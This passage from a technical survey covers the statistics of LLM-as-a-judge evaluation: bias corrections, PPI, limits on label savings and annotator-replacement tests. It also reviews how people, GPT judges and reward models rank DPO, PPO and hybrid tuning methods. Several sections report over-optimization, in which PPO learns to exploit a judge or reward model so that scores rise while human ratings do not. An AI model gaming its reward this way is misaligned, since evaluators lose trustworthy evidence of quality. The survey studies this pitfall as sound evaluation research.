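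*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same error rates to adjust the target instead of the estimate. It calculates the result that the judge would report for a model exactly at the target, and tests the model against that. For method B, the judge would report a true win rate of 50% as $0.4 + (0.9-0.4)\times 0.5 = 65\%$, so its 67.5% is much weaker evidence of a real lead than it seems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

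Measuring the judge's error rates on one method and reusing them for another avoids the expense of labeling a separate set for each, but it can enlarge a false lead. In the example above, applying A's error rates to B would give B a corrected win rate of 79% and increase its false lead from 14.5 points to 24.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating its two error rates. The judge grades $N$ comparisons. On $n$ others, researchers collect both a human label $s_j$ and a judge verdict $\tilde s_j$, each equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

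$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

If the judge gives method B a win rate of 67.5% on 10,000 prompts, but on 200 labeled prompts its win rate for B is 68% and the human one is 55%, the 13-point difference is subtracted and the estimate is $67.5 - 13 = 54.5\%$. PPI++ refines this method by adjusting the weight given to the judge's verdicts. If the verdicts are uninformative, their weight falls to zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels. For method A, with 200 labels and unlimited verdicts, PPI++ reduces the margin of error from 7 points with human labels alone to about 5.5.

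Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the conditions under which such estimates have a smaller variance than those from the error-rate correction. But PPI needs the labeled comparisons to be representative of the rest. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the method's true win rate differs between the labeled prompts and the others, perhaps because researchers chose unusually hard prompts to label. Their own correction allows for this difference, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both sets.

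Fiedler tested both approaches on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. The task was to estimate how much more accurate Gemma 3 12B was than Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table gives the estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
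| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Sharing error rates gave a worse estimate than making no correction, and in biology that estimate put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. PPI++ was the best of the four, though it overstated Gemma's lead in biology.

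Fiedler recommends checking $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for each model before trusting a correction. $J$ is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. In biology, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, which clearly warned against sharing error rates between the models. In mathematics, the two values were not significantly different, but sharing error rates still produced a false lead. A good result on this check therefore doesn't guarantee that the correction is reliable, especially when the models are nearly tied.

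### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can save only so many human labels, however many verdicts it provides. If $r$ is the correlation between human labels and judge verdicts, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

times their number. The result assumes randomly sampled items and yes-or-no outcomes. For evenly matched methods and a judge that is equally accurate in both directions, $r = 2q-1$. A judge that is right 65% of the time makes 100 labels worth at most 110, one that is right 80% of the time makes them worth 156, and one that is right 90% of the time makes them worth 278.

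If the judge's agreement with the true labels is no higher than the evaluated model's own score, $r^2$ cannot exceed one half, and using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of true labels. This limit matters most on tests with correct answers, where a new model may be more capable than its judge. It usually doesn't apply when win rates are near 50%, because a useful judge agrees with people more than half the time. At those win rates, a judge must be right about 85% of the time to help as much as doubling the labels, which is also the threshold Lee and colleagues found for their correction.

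The savings stayed below a factor of two for all six models on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. On MMLU, they exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of human preferences in a set of Arena votes. If its errors were equally common in both directions, 100 human votes combined with its predictions would be about as informative as 116 human votes alone.

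A judge can agree with people often without reducing the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model wins 90% of its comparisons and a judge picks that model at random 90% of the time. The judge agrees with people on 82% of items and gets the win rate right, but its verdicts are unrelated to which comparisons the model won. Researchers who don't know in advance that the judge is unbiased would need as many human labels to check it as to measure the win rate directly.

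Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can save more labels on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. They also found that using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving on MMLU, but it stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models. They add that sampling separately from different kinds of prompt may help a little.

Other work focuses on ranking the models. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combines a few comparisons made by humans with many made by a strong model to give each model a range of possible ranks, with a guaranteed probability that the ranges contain the true ranking. Most PPI methods assume that researchers choose comparisons without regard to earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this assumption, so evaluators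 can focus human votes on the pairs of models that are still hard to rank.

### Correction without human labels

It would be cheaper to estimate a judge's bias from its own verdicts, but these may not contain the necessary information. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examined a natural approach, which adds a bias term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + h\big)$$

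Here $\theta_a$ is the quality of answer $a$, $x_a$ is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, $c$ is the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, and $h$ is its bias toward the answer shown first. Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from $c$ leaves every probability unchanged. The verdicts are therefore equally consistent with elaborate answers being better and with the judge overrating them. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit was exactly the same for every value of $c$, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. Researchers can separate position bias from quality by showing the same two answers in both orders.

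A program will still produce a "corrected" ranking, but only by assuming that an answer's quality is unrelated to how elaborate it is. When Xu and colleagues made that assumption true by design, five inexpensive, biased judges benefited from the correction, which increased the share of the five best answers they recovered by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for the leading models, which did not have the bias. When better answers tend to be more elaborate, the correction can make the ranking worse.

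AlpacaEval's length correction avoids this problem because it estimates one quality for each model rather than for each answer, and a model's answers vary in length. When each answer has its own quality, Xu and colleagues recommend either showing the judge terse and elaborate versions of the same content to measure the bias, or using at least ten trusted labels to check whether the correction helps.

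### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

People disagree with one another, so no fixed value of kappa shows that a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead compares the judge with individual people. The test needs at least three people who rate the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out each person in turn and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge agrees better with the others. If three people vote A, A and B, and the judge picks A, the judge does better than the third person on that item. When the two do equally well, both get credit.

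For each person, a statistical test then checks whether the judge's share of credited items exceeds the person's share minus a chosen allowance for the judge's lower cost. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it succeeds against at least half the people. On nine of the study's ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed.

The requirement that the same people rate every item excludes many preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes it. The test draws three human ratings per item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. It repeats this on resampled items, and the judge passes if the results show with 95% confidence that disagreement, $1-\alpha$, rises by less than 10%. Alpha among the human raters was 0.28 on the MultiPref preference data,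 so to pass, the judge had to keep alpha above about 0.21.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. The judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations with step-by-step prompting, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough for the test. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When people barely agree, with a human alpha below 0.1, even random answers can pass, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

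Both tests measure agreement on individual items, so a judge can pass them and still favor one training method. A team that wants to rank DPO against PPO also needs human labels on each method's answers to check whether the judge's errors favor one method.

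## How often people, GPT judges and reward models agree on the same answers

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge for their main results on TL;DR. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the dataset's human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. To check these judgments, they had people and GPT-4 compare the same pairs of summaries. The human labels can show whether GPT-4's errors favor one method.

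### The human study in the DPO paper

To cover a range of quality, the study used summaries from a DPO model, an SFT model and a PPO model sampled at temperature 1, which makes its token choices more random and its summaries worse. It compared each set with summaries from the same PPO model at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token and performs best.

The raters were 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford, who each compared 25 pairs. One finished too late for the analysis. Two people judged each of the 150 DPO pairs and 100 high-temperature PPO pairs, and one person judged each of the 125 SFT pairs. The instructions discouraged raters from answering "I can't tell" but allowed it. The researchers dropped these answers, which made up about 1% of the total.

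GPT-4 judged the pairs with two prompts. In the simple prompt, its task was to choose the summary that better covered the most important points of the post. With this prompt, GPT-4 favored long and repetitive summaries more than people did, so the concise prompt added an instruction to penalize unimportant details and a statement that a good summary is precise and concise.

| Against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
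|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (simple) with a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement of GPT-4 (concise) with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

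On the DPO pairs, GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but it ranked DPO below PPO, while people ranked DPO above it. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 ranked DPO above PPO, as people did, although it agreed with them on fewer pairs than with the simple prompt.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. The gap between 70% and 65% is within the margin of error. The human win rate of 58% has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so even people's preference for DPO over PPO is only just statistically significant.

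### Which method the disagreements favored

The table lets us work out how the disagreements were divided. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 and people disagreed on 30% of the DPO judgments, and GPT-4's win rate for DPO was 11 points lower than people's. People must therefore have chosen DPO and GPT-4 chosen PPO in about 20.5% of judgments, with the reverse in about 9.5%. The next table gives these shares and kappa for every comparison; the paper reports neither. The shares can be off by about a point because we calculated them from rounded percentages.

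| Method and GPT-4 prompt | Only the person chose the method | Only GPT-4 chose the method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, simple | 20.5% | 9.5% | 0.41 |
| DPO, concise | 18.5% | 14.5% | 0.33 |
| SFT, simple | 19.5% | 3.5% | 0.51 |
| SFT, concise | 16% | 5% | 0.56 |
| PPO at temperature 1, simple | 9% | 5% | 0.45 |
| PPO at temperature 1, concise | 10% | 5% | 0.40 |

The concise prompt produced more disagreements with human raters about DPO than the simple prompt did, but they were more evenly balanced, so more of them canceled out in the win rate. A team that chose its prompt by agreement alone would have picked the simple one and reported that PPO beat DPO.

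In all six rows, GPT-4 rated the opponent, PPO at temperature 0, more favorably than people did. The difference was largest for SFT. When GPT-4 with the simple prompt disagreed with the human rater, it chose PPO about 24 times and SFT about 4 times, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. People gave SFT a 43% win rate with a margin of error of about 9 points, so they may have seen no real difference between SFT and PPO. GPT-4 picked PPO 73% of the time, so using GPT-4 alone would have greatly exaggerated how much PPO had improved the model.

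High-temperature PPO's summaries were so poor that a judge that always picked the other summary would have agreed with people 83% of the time, which makes the 86% agreement on that comparison less impressive. After correcting for chance, GPT-4 with the simple prompt had about the same agreement with people on high-temperature PPO (kappa 0.45) as on the much closer DPO comparison (0.41). Between two people, kappa was 0.54 for high-temperature PPO and only 0.28 for DPO.

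Such low agreement between people limits how often any judge can agree with them. If two people agree 65% of the time and make their choices independently, even a judge that always picked the more popular summary would agree with a single person at most 77% of the time. GPT-4's 70% is closer to that limit than to the 50% expected from guessing.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because it gave GPT-4 win rates closer to those from human raters. This was reasonable, but they chose the prompt using the same human ratings that they cited as evidence of its reliability. A new set of human ratings would have been a stronger test. The choice of prompt also determined which method GPT-4 ranked first in the direct comparison.

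### Results without a human check

The human study covered only TL;DR. For dialogue on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 received a different prompt, which asked which reply was more helpful, and nobody checked its verdicts against new human ratings. A check would have been useful, as one published example shows. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's reply, "11", and called it accurate.

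GPT-4 also judged the TL;DR models' summaries of news articles, using the concise prompt adapted to the new task. At temperature 0, it preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. These gaps between DPO and PPO are larger than the one on TL;DR, but it is unclear whether people would have found them too, since GPT-4's bias could differ on news.

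### KTO and DPO according to people and GPT-4

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with their own method, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable rather than from pairs. They tuned Mistral 7B with each method on conversations from the OpenAssistant project. Workers at an annotation company compared each model's replies with those in the dataset. The workers skipped questions that needed special knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons per method.

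| Evaluator | KTO win rate | DPO win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.9% | 62.1% | 10.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 65.2% | 60.0% | 5.2 points |

The difference between KTO and DPO was statistically significant in human judgments but not in GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgments 68.7% of the time for KTO and 65.9% for DPO.

The evidence that people see an improvement GPT-4 misses is weak. Both ranked KTO first, by 10.8 points according to people and 5.2 according to GPT-4. Those leads differ by 5.6 points, which could easily happen by chance with samples this small. GPT-4 would have needed to judge about 1,350 prompts per method to reliably detect a true 5.2-point difference.

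The evaluators also had somewhat different tasks. Judging by the margins of error, GPT-4 rated more than twice as many prompts as people did, probably including the specialist questions that the workers skipped. GPT-4's instructions mentioned helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, while the workers chose the more appropriate reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest on theoretical grounds that the difference was larger in the human judgments because KTO directly optimizes a model of how much people value an answer. The experiment can't separate this effect from chance or from the differences between the tasks.

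If GPT-4's overall win rates also held for the prompts that people judged, kappa would be about 0.27 for KTO and 0.28 for DPO. GPT-4's slightly higher raw agreement with people on KTO would then be due only to KTO's higher win rate.

### Moderate agreement on answers, close agreement on rankings

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could replace people in both labeling the training data and grading the results. They tuned LLaMA 7B in several ways. Crowdworkers supplied the preferences and graded the tuned models in one version of the experiment, and simulated raters did both jobs in the other. The simulated raters were 13 setups of GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Graders compared the tuned models' answers to 805 test instructions with answers from Davinci003.

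The simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). Yet the simulated and human rankings of whole systems had a rank correlation of 0.98.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | – |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
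| Expert iteration (SFT on best-of-$n$ answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further SFT on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B without tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two results are compatible because the systems differ so much in quality. If the simulated raters made random mistakes and agreed with people 65% of the time on every system, each system's win rate would be only 30% as far from 50% as it is with human raters. GPT-4's win rate would fall from 69.8% to about 56%, and untuned LLaMA's would rise from 6.5% to 37%. With 805 instructions, the standard error is below 2 points, so these systems would still be easy to rank. But the 3.6-point gap that human raters found between the two SFT models would shrink to about 1 point, and chance could easily reverse it.

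The actual win rates from the simulated raters are much further apart than this, so agreement must have been well above 65% when one answer was clearly worse. For example, the simulated raters chose untuned LLaMA's answer 11.3% of the time, and people chose it 6.5% of the time. Even if they never chose it on the same instruction, they would agree on about 82% of instructions. Agreement on MT-Bench also rose with the gap between the models.

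People and the simulated raters ranked two pairs of models in opposite orders. People ranked the model trained on 10,000 examples above the one trained on 52,000, and PPO above ChatGPT, both by small margins. Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which probably hurt it, since both kinds of raters liked longer answers.

The rank correlation was 0.94 among the systems that the researchers trained, but there were only six of them. The experiment doesn't show whether people and simulated raters agree about DPO and PPO, because the simulated raters gave both methods 46.8% and people did not evaluate DPO.

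### When people rated the PPO model trained in simulation

For PPO, the table's two columns describe different models. The simulated raters graded a model trained on simulated preferences, and people graded one trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues trained the second with a KL penalty ten times as strong. The high rank correlation therefore suggests that a method that works well in simulation will also work well when used to train on human data. It does not mean that people and simulated raters would give the same model similar win rates.

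In a separate test, people gave the best PPO model trained on simulated preferences a 43% win rate, slightly below the 44% of the SFT model it started from. Simulated raters had given the SFT model 36.7% and the PPO model 46.8%, a gain of about 10 points. Both tests presumably used the same PPO model, in which case the human raters saw none of that gain.

The simulated raters also provided the preferences used to train this model, although the researchers randomly reversed some of the labels. Using these raters to grade the model has the same weakness as scoring a model with the reward model it was trained on. PPO learned what the raters liked, which people did not value as much.

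A PPO model trained on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt was better than one trained on preferences from the 13 setups. Its win rate was 50% when people judged the outputs, compared with 55% for PPO trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the most realistic simulation of human raters is not the best source of training data, because it also reproduces their inconsistency.

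### How a consistent GPT-4 judge hid over-optimization

The single GPT-4 prompt also failed to reproduce over-optimization. Running PPO for longer or drawing more answers in best-of-$n$ sampling raised scores on the training reward model, but win rates according to people rose and then fell. The noisy simulated raters reproduced the fall. When the single GPT-4 prompt both supplied the preferences and graded the results, win rates never fell, and best-of-1,024 appeared far better than PPO, although PPO was ahead in the human experiment.

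One GPT-4 prompt agreed with the human majority 68% of the time, more than the pool of 13 did, so low agreement does not explain the failure. The researchers suspect GPT-4 was too consistent. One person's choice differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, while one GPT-4 judgment differed from the majority of its repeated judgments only 10% of the time. A reward model can learn such consistent preferences more accurately, leaving PPO fewer errors to exploit.

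A follow-up test supports this explanation. When the researchers used the 13 setups without reversed labels, win rates in best-of-$n$ sampling kept rising, and random reversals accounted for most of the fall. However, they chose a 25% reversal rate because it was the lowest they tried that produced over-optimization, so the match with people was partly a result of that choice.

The experiment shows that using one consistent judge for both the training labels and the grading can make much more optimization look safe than people's ratings would support. Because it changed the labels and the grader at the same time, it doesn't show that GPT-4 would miss over-optimization in a model trained on human preferences.

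### Agreement on a shared bias

People and the simulated raters also shared some biases. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people chose that answer 69% of the time and the simulated raters 63%.

Tuning made answers longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, compared with 570 for best-of-16 sampling and 637 for PPO. (The paper gives the PPO figure in tokens, probably by mistake, since answers were limited to 300 tokens.) For example, when asked for five common causes of stress, the SFT model named them in one sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list and explained each one.

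Some of that extra detail is probably useful, but when people and a judge are both biased toward longer answers, their agreement doesn't show how much of it is. Several reward models can share this bias.

### A newer judge on answers from several tuning methods

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied what happens when a model learns preferences on one kind of question and then answers another. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference tuning in one step. In one test, the models learned from answers on a Reddit forum for engineers and then answered questions from a cooking forum.

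GPT-5-nano compared the models' answers with those in the dataset. To check its verdicts, the researchers recruited five volunteers and had three of them judge 60 pairs from each forum. The volunteers needed no expertise. Unlike GPT-5-nano, they could declare a tie, but the results exclude ties.

| Evaluators | Engineering: agreement (kappa) | Cooking: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 and GPT-5-nano | 78.0% (0.55) | 75.0% (0.48) |
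| Rater 2 and GPT-5-nano | 72.5% (0.23) | 80.0% (0.30) |
| Rater 3 and GPT-5-nano | 61.7% (0.25) | 61.8% (0.22) |
| Two raters, average | 69.3% (0.25) | 77.2% (0.30) |

GPT-5-nano agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, as GPT-4 had in the earlier studies. On the cooking questions, it agreed most often with rater 2, but its kappa was higher with rater 1, because chance alone would have produced more agreement with rater 2. Each figure is based on at most 60 pairs, so the margins of error are at least 10 points and the differences between raters may be partly due to chance.

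The check also doesn't show whether GPT-5-nano favored one of the tuning methods. The pairs came from many combinations of method and training data, with too few from each to calculate separate error rates. Karouzos and colleagues checked the judge only on these helpfulness questions and did not collect human ratings of the summaries it also judged.

Agreement between people and GPT judges would not reveal that a model repeats the same template across its answers. GPT-5-nano judged a DPO model's news summaries better than human-written ones in 78.5% of comparisons. The model was trained on preferences built from a larger model's answers, and its summaries of articles on food trends, tourism on Greek islands and football rules all followed the same template, beginning with "The article discusses". Each summary can look good on its own, so a person who rates one pair at a time would probably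 miss the repetition too. Evaluators would have to read many of the model's answers together to notice it.

GPT-5-nano is a small model, but a larger one may not agree with people much more often. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68% of a set of Arena votes, close to GPT-4's rates of agreement with people in the DPO and KTO papers. This suggests that disagreement between people still limits how often a judge can match them. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't show whether judges have improved.

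### Reward models compared with people, judges and one another

Reward models agree with people at roughly similar rates, matching 56.6% to 66.6% of individual Arena votes in tests by Frick and colleagues. Reward models can also disagree often with each other. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) compared three reward models with Eurus, a more accurate one that it treated as the truth. On the AlpacaFarm instructions, the average rank correlation with Eurus was 0.32 for SHP-Large, 0.39 for SHP-XL and 0.40 for the OpenAssistant reward model.

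A rank correlation is hard to compare with a percentage of matching choices. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and these correlations apply to answers to the same instruction, two reward models would choose the same answer in about 61% of pairs at a correlation of 0.32 and about 64% at 0.40. Both percentages are close to the agreement between GPT-4 and people in the KTO study, although both evaluators here are reward models.

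Even such modest agreement can be useful for selecting answers. Under the same assumptions, if the OpenAssistant model were used to select the best of 128 answers, the selected answer's Eurus score would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average, compared with about 2.6 if Eurus were used to select it. The gain may be smaller in practice because a reward model's errors tend to be worst among its highest-scoring answers.

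Over-optimization also lowers agreement between a reward model and a language-model judge. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, the training reward model and the noisy simulated raters both favored the more optimized models at first but later disagreed. An agreement rate measured on the SFT model's answers could therefore overstate agreement on a heavily tuned model's answers. Researchers would need to measure it again on the answers they want to evaluate.

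### Why agreement rates differ between studies

The way researchers define agreement can change the figure even if the judge and the answers stay the same. Suppose each pair has one answer that most people prefer. Each person chooses it 75% of the time and the judge chooses it 80% of the time, all independently. The results then depend on the comparison:

| What the researchers compare | Agreement |
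|---|---|
| Two people | 62.5% |
| The judge and one person | 65% |
| The judge and the majority of three people | 71% |
| The judge and the more popular answer | 80% |

Rafailov and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with individual people (70%), while Dubois and colleagues measured how often their simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people (65%). The same judge will usually agree more often with a majority than with an individual, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

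Agreement also depends on how a study handles close pairs, since forced guesses lower it and dropping ties raises it. The volunteers in the DPO study almost never declared a tie, so their judgments probably include many guesses.

Selecting raters can also raise agreement. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. They later removed one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may well have been guessing, but someone who consistently disagreed with GPT-4 for good reasons could have the same match rate. Removing raters for low agreement with GPT-4 raises the remaining group's agreement with it, which weakens a test of whether GPT-4 agrees with people.

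Papers could make their results easier to compare by reporting four counts for each pair of methods: how often both evaluators chose the first method, how often both chose the second, and how often they split each way. Readers could then calculate the agreement rate, kappa and both win rates, and see which method each evaluator chose more often when they disagreed.

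## How DPO, PPO and hybrid methods rank under each measure

Published comparisons of DPO, PPO and their hybrids differ on which is best, partly because they use different evaluators. The studies also differ in their starting models, preference data and how carefully PPO was tuned.

### Mixed Preference Optimization

Gou and Nguyen built their hybrid, which runs DPO on easy pairs and then PPO on hard prompts, on Llama 2 7B. A pair counted as easy if the reward scores of the SFT model's two answers differed by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 2, HH-RLHF yielded about 20,000 easy pairs and 60,000 hard prompts. These are the average reward scores on test prompts:

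| Method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.938 | 1.108 |
| DPO | 1.499 | 2.911 |
| PPO | 2.513 | 3.460 |
| Hybrid, threshold 1 | 2.220 | 3.569 |
| Hybrid, threshold 2 | 2.801 | 3.784 |

The scores come from the reward model used to train PPO and the hybrid, so they are a circular test of those two methods. On HH-RLHF, whether the hybrid ranks above or below PPO also depends on the threshold.

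The hybrid's score fell from 2.80 to 1.92 when the KL penalty used the SFT model as its reference instead of the DPO model. Gou and Nguyen conclude that a better reference model makes PPO more effective. But measuring the penalty from the DPO model also lets the hybrid move further from the SFT model without a larger penalty, and moving further tends to raise the training reward whether or not the answers improve.

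The other two instruments compared only the hybrid (with a threshold of 2) and PPO:

| Evaluator | Prompts | Hybrid wins | Tie | PPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | HH-RLHF | 38.6% | 39.0% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | TL;DR | 64.0% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| People | HH-RLHF, helpful | 62.0% | 19.3% | 18.7% |
| People | HH-RLHF, harmless | 16.0% | 78.0% | 6.0% |

DPO therefore ranks last among the tuned models only by reward score. That score is uncertain, because a separate experiment in the paper gives 1.859 for DPO trained on all of HH-RLHF, which is still well below PPO's score.

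The hybrid's lead over PPO in reward was similar on the two datasets, at 0.29 and 0.32, but its lead in GPT-4 Turbo's judgments was 16 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 55 on TL;DR. Reward gaps on different datasets may not be on the same scale, but there was no reason to expect such a difference from the reward scores alone.

Three experts each compared the models' answers to 50 helpful and 50 harmless prompts, giving 150 ratings per category. On the harmless prompts, the hybrid won 24 ratings and PPO won 9. If the ratings were independent, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. But ratings of the same pair of answers are correlated. If the three experts had always agreed, the result would be equivalent to 8 wins and 3 losses, and the probability would rise to about 23%. Using the experts' kappa of 0.52 as the correlation between their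 ratings gives about 6%. The harmless result is therefore weak evidence for the hybrid, while its 43-point lead on helpful prompts is significant under any of these assumptions.

### PPO and iterative DPO

Xu and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, but scored the results with a held-out OpenAssistant reward model. They compared PPO with iterative DPO and with plain DPO trained on the dataset's own pairs. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 100 prompts against the SFT model's answers and the dataset's preferred answers.

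| Method | Held-out reward score | GPT-4 wins and losses against SFT | GPT-4 wins and losses against preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53–16 | 55–24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54–13 | 55–27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58–13 | 57–22 |

PPO ranks first in every column, but how far it leads depends on the measure. By reward score, PPO improved on the SFT model by more than twice as much as DPO did (0.186 against 0.079). The two were much closer when GPT-4 was the judge, with PPO leading the SFT model by 45 points and DPO leading it by 37. In comparisons with the preferred answers, the three tuned models are too close to tell apart with 100 prompts.

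Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 and people compare PPO directly with both kinds of DPO. Four people judged each pair.

| PPO's opponent | Evaluator | PPO wins | Tie | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| Iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

None of these leads is statistically significant on its own. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 about 20% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 36 to 28 about 38% of the time. If the human results also come from 100 separate verdicts, those chances are 8% for DPO and 64% for iterative DPO.

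GPT-4 agreed with people on 60% of the comparisons with DPO and 61% of those with iterative DPO. These rates are lower than those in the original DPO paper, but if ties were counted as a third option, agreement by chance would be only about 35% and 33%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be around 0.4 for both, similar to GPT-4's agreement with people on the DPO paper's summaries.

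Overall, the three measures support ranking PPO above plain DPO in this experiment. The evidence that PPO beats iterative DPO comes mainly from reward-model scores.

### Safety scores and code tests

Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They scored the answers with two published models that they had not used in training. Lower harm scores are better, and the helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model that the dataset's creators released.

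| Method (Llama 2 7B) | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

Iterative DPO nearly matched PPO on safety, so a team that measured only safety would have rated the two methods as equal. Over four rounds, iterative DPO's share of safe answers rose from 86.7% to 99.9%, while its helpfulness barely changed.

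For programming, the researchers could use tests instead of an evaluator. Each model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem in CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The researchers ran these programs on the public tests, then submitted up to ten per problem to the hidden tests. Among the models based on Code Llama 34B, the PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, the iterative DPO model 3.2% and the plain DPO model none.

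Judge bias cannot explain that ranking. But after one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing many meaningless fragments of code, so its score of zero reflects a failed training run and is little evidence of how a well-tuned DPO model would do. PPO also did not always help. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

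### A study in which DPO beats PPO

In *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) used similar measures on HH-RLHF and TL;DR and found the opposite order. They tuned Pythia 2.8B with PPO, DPO and their own hybrid, value-based calibration (VCB). VCB trains on several answers from the SFT model and adjusts their probabilities in proportion to their reward scores.

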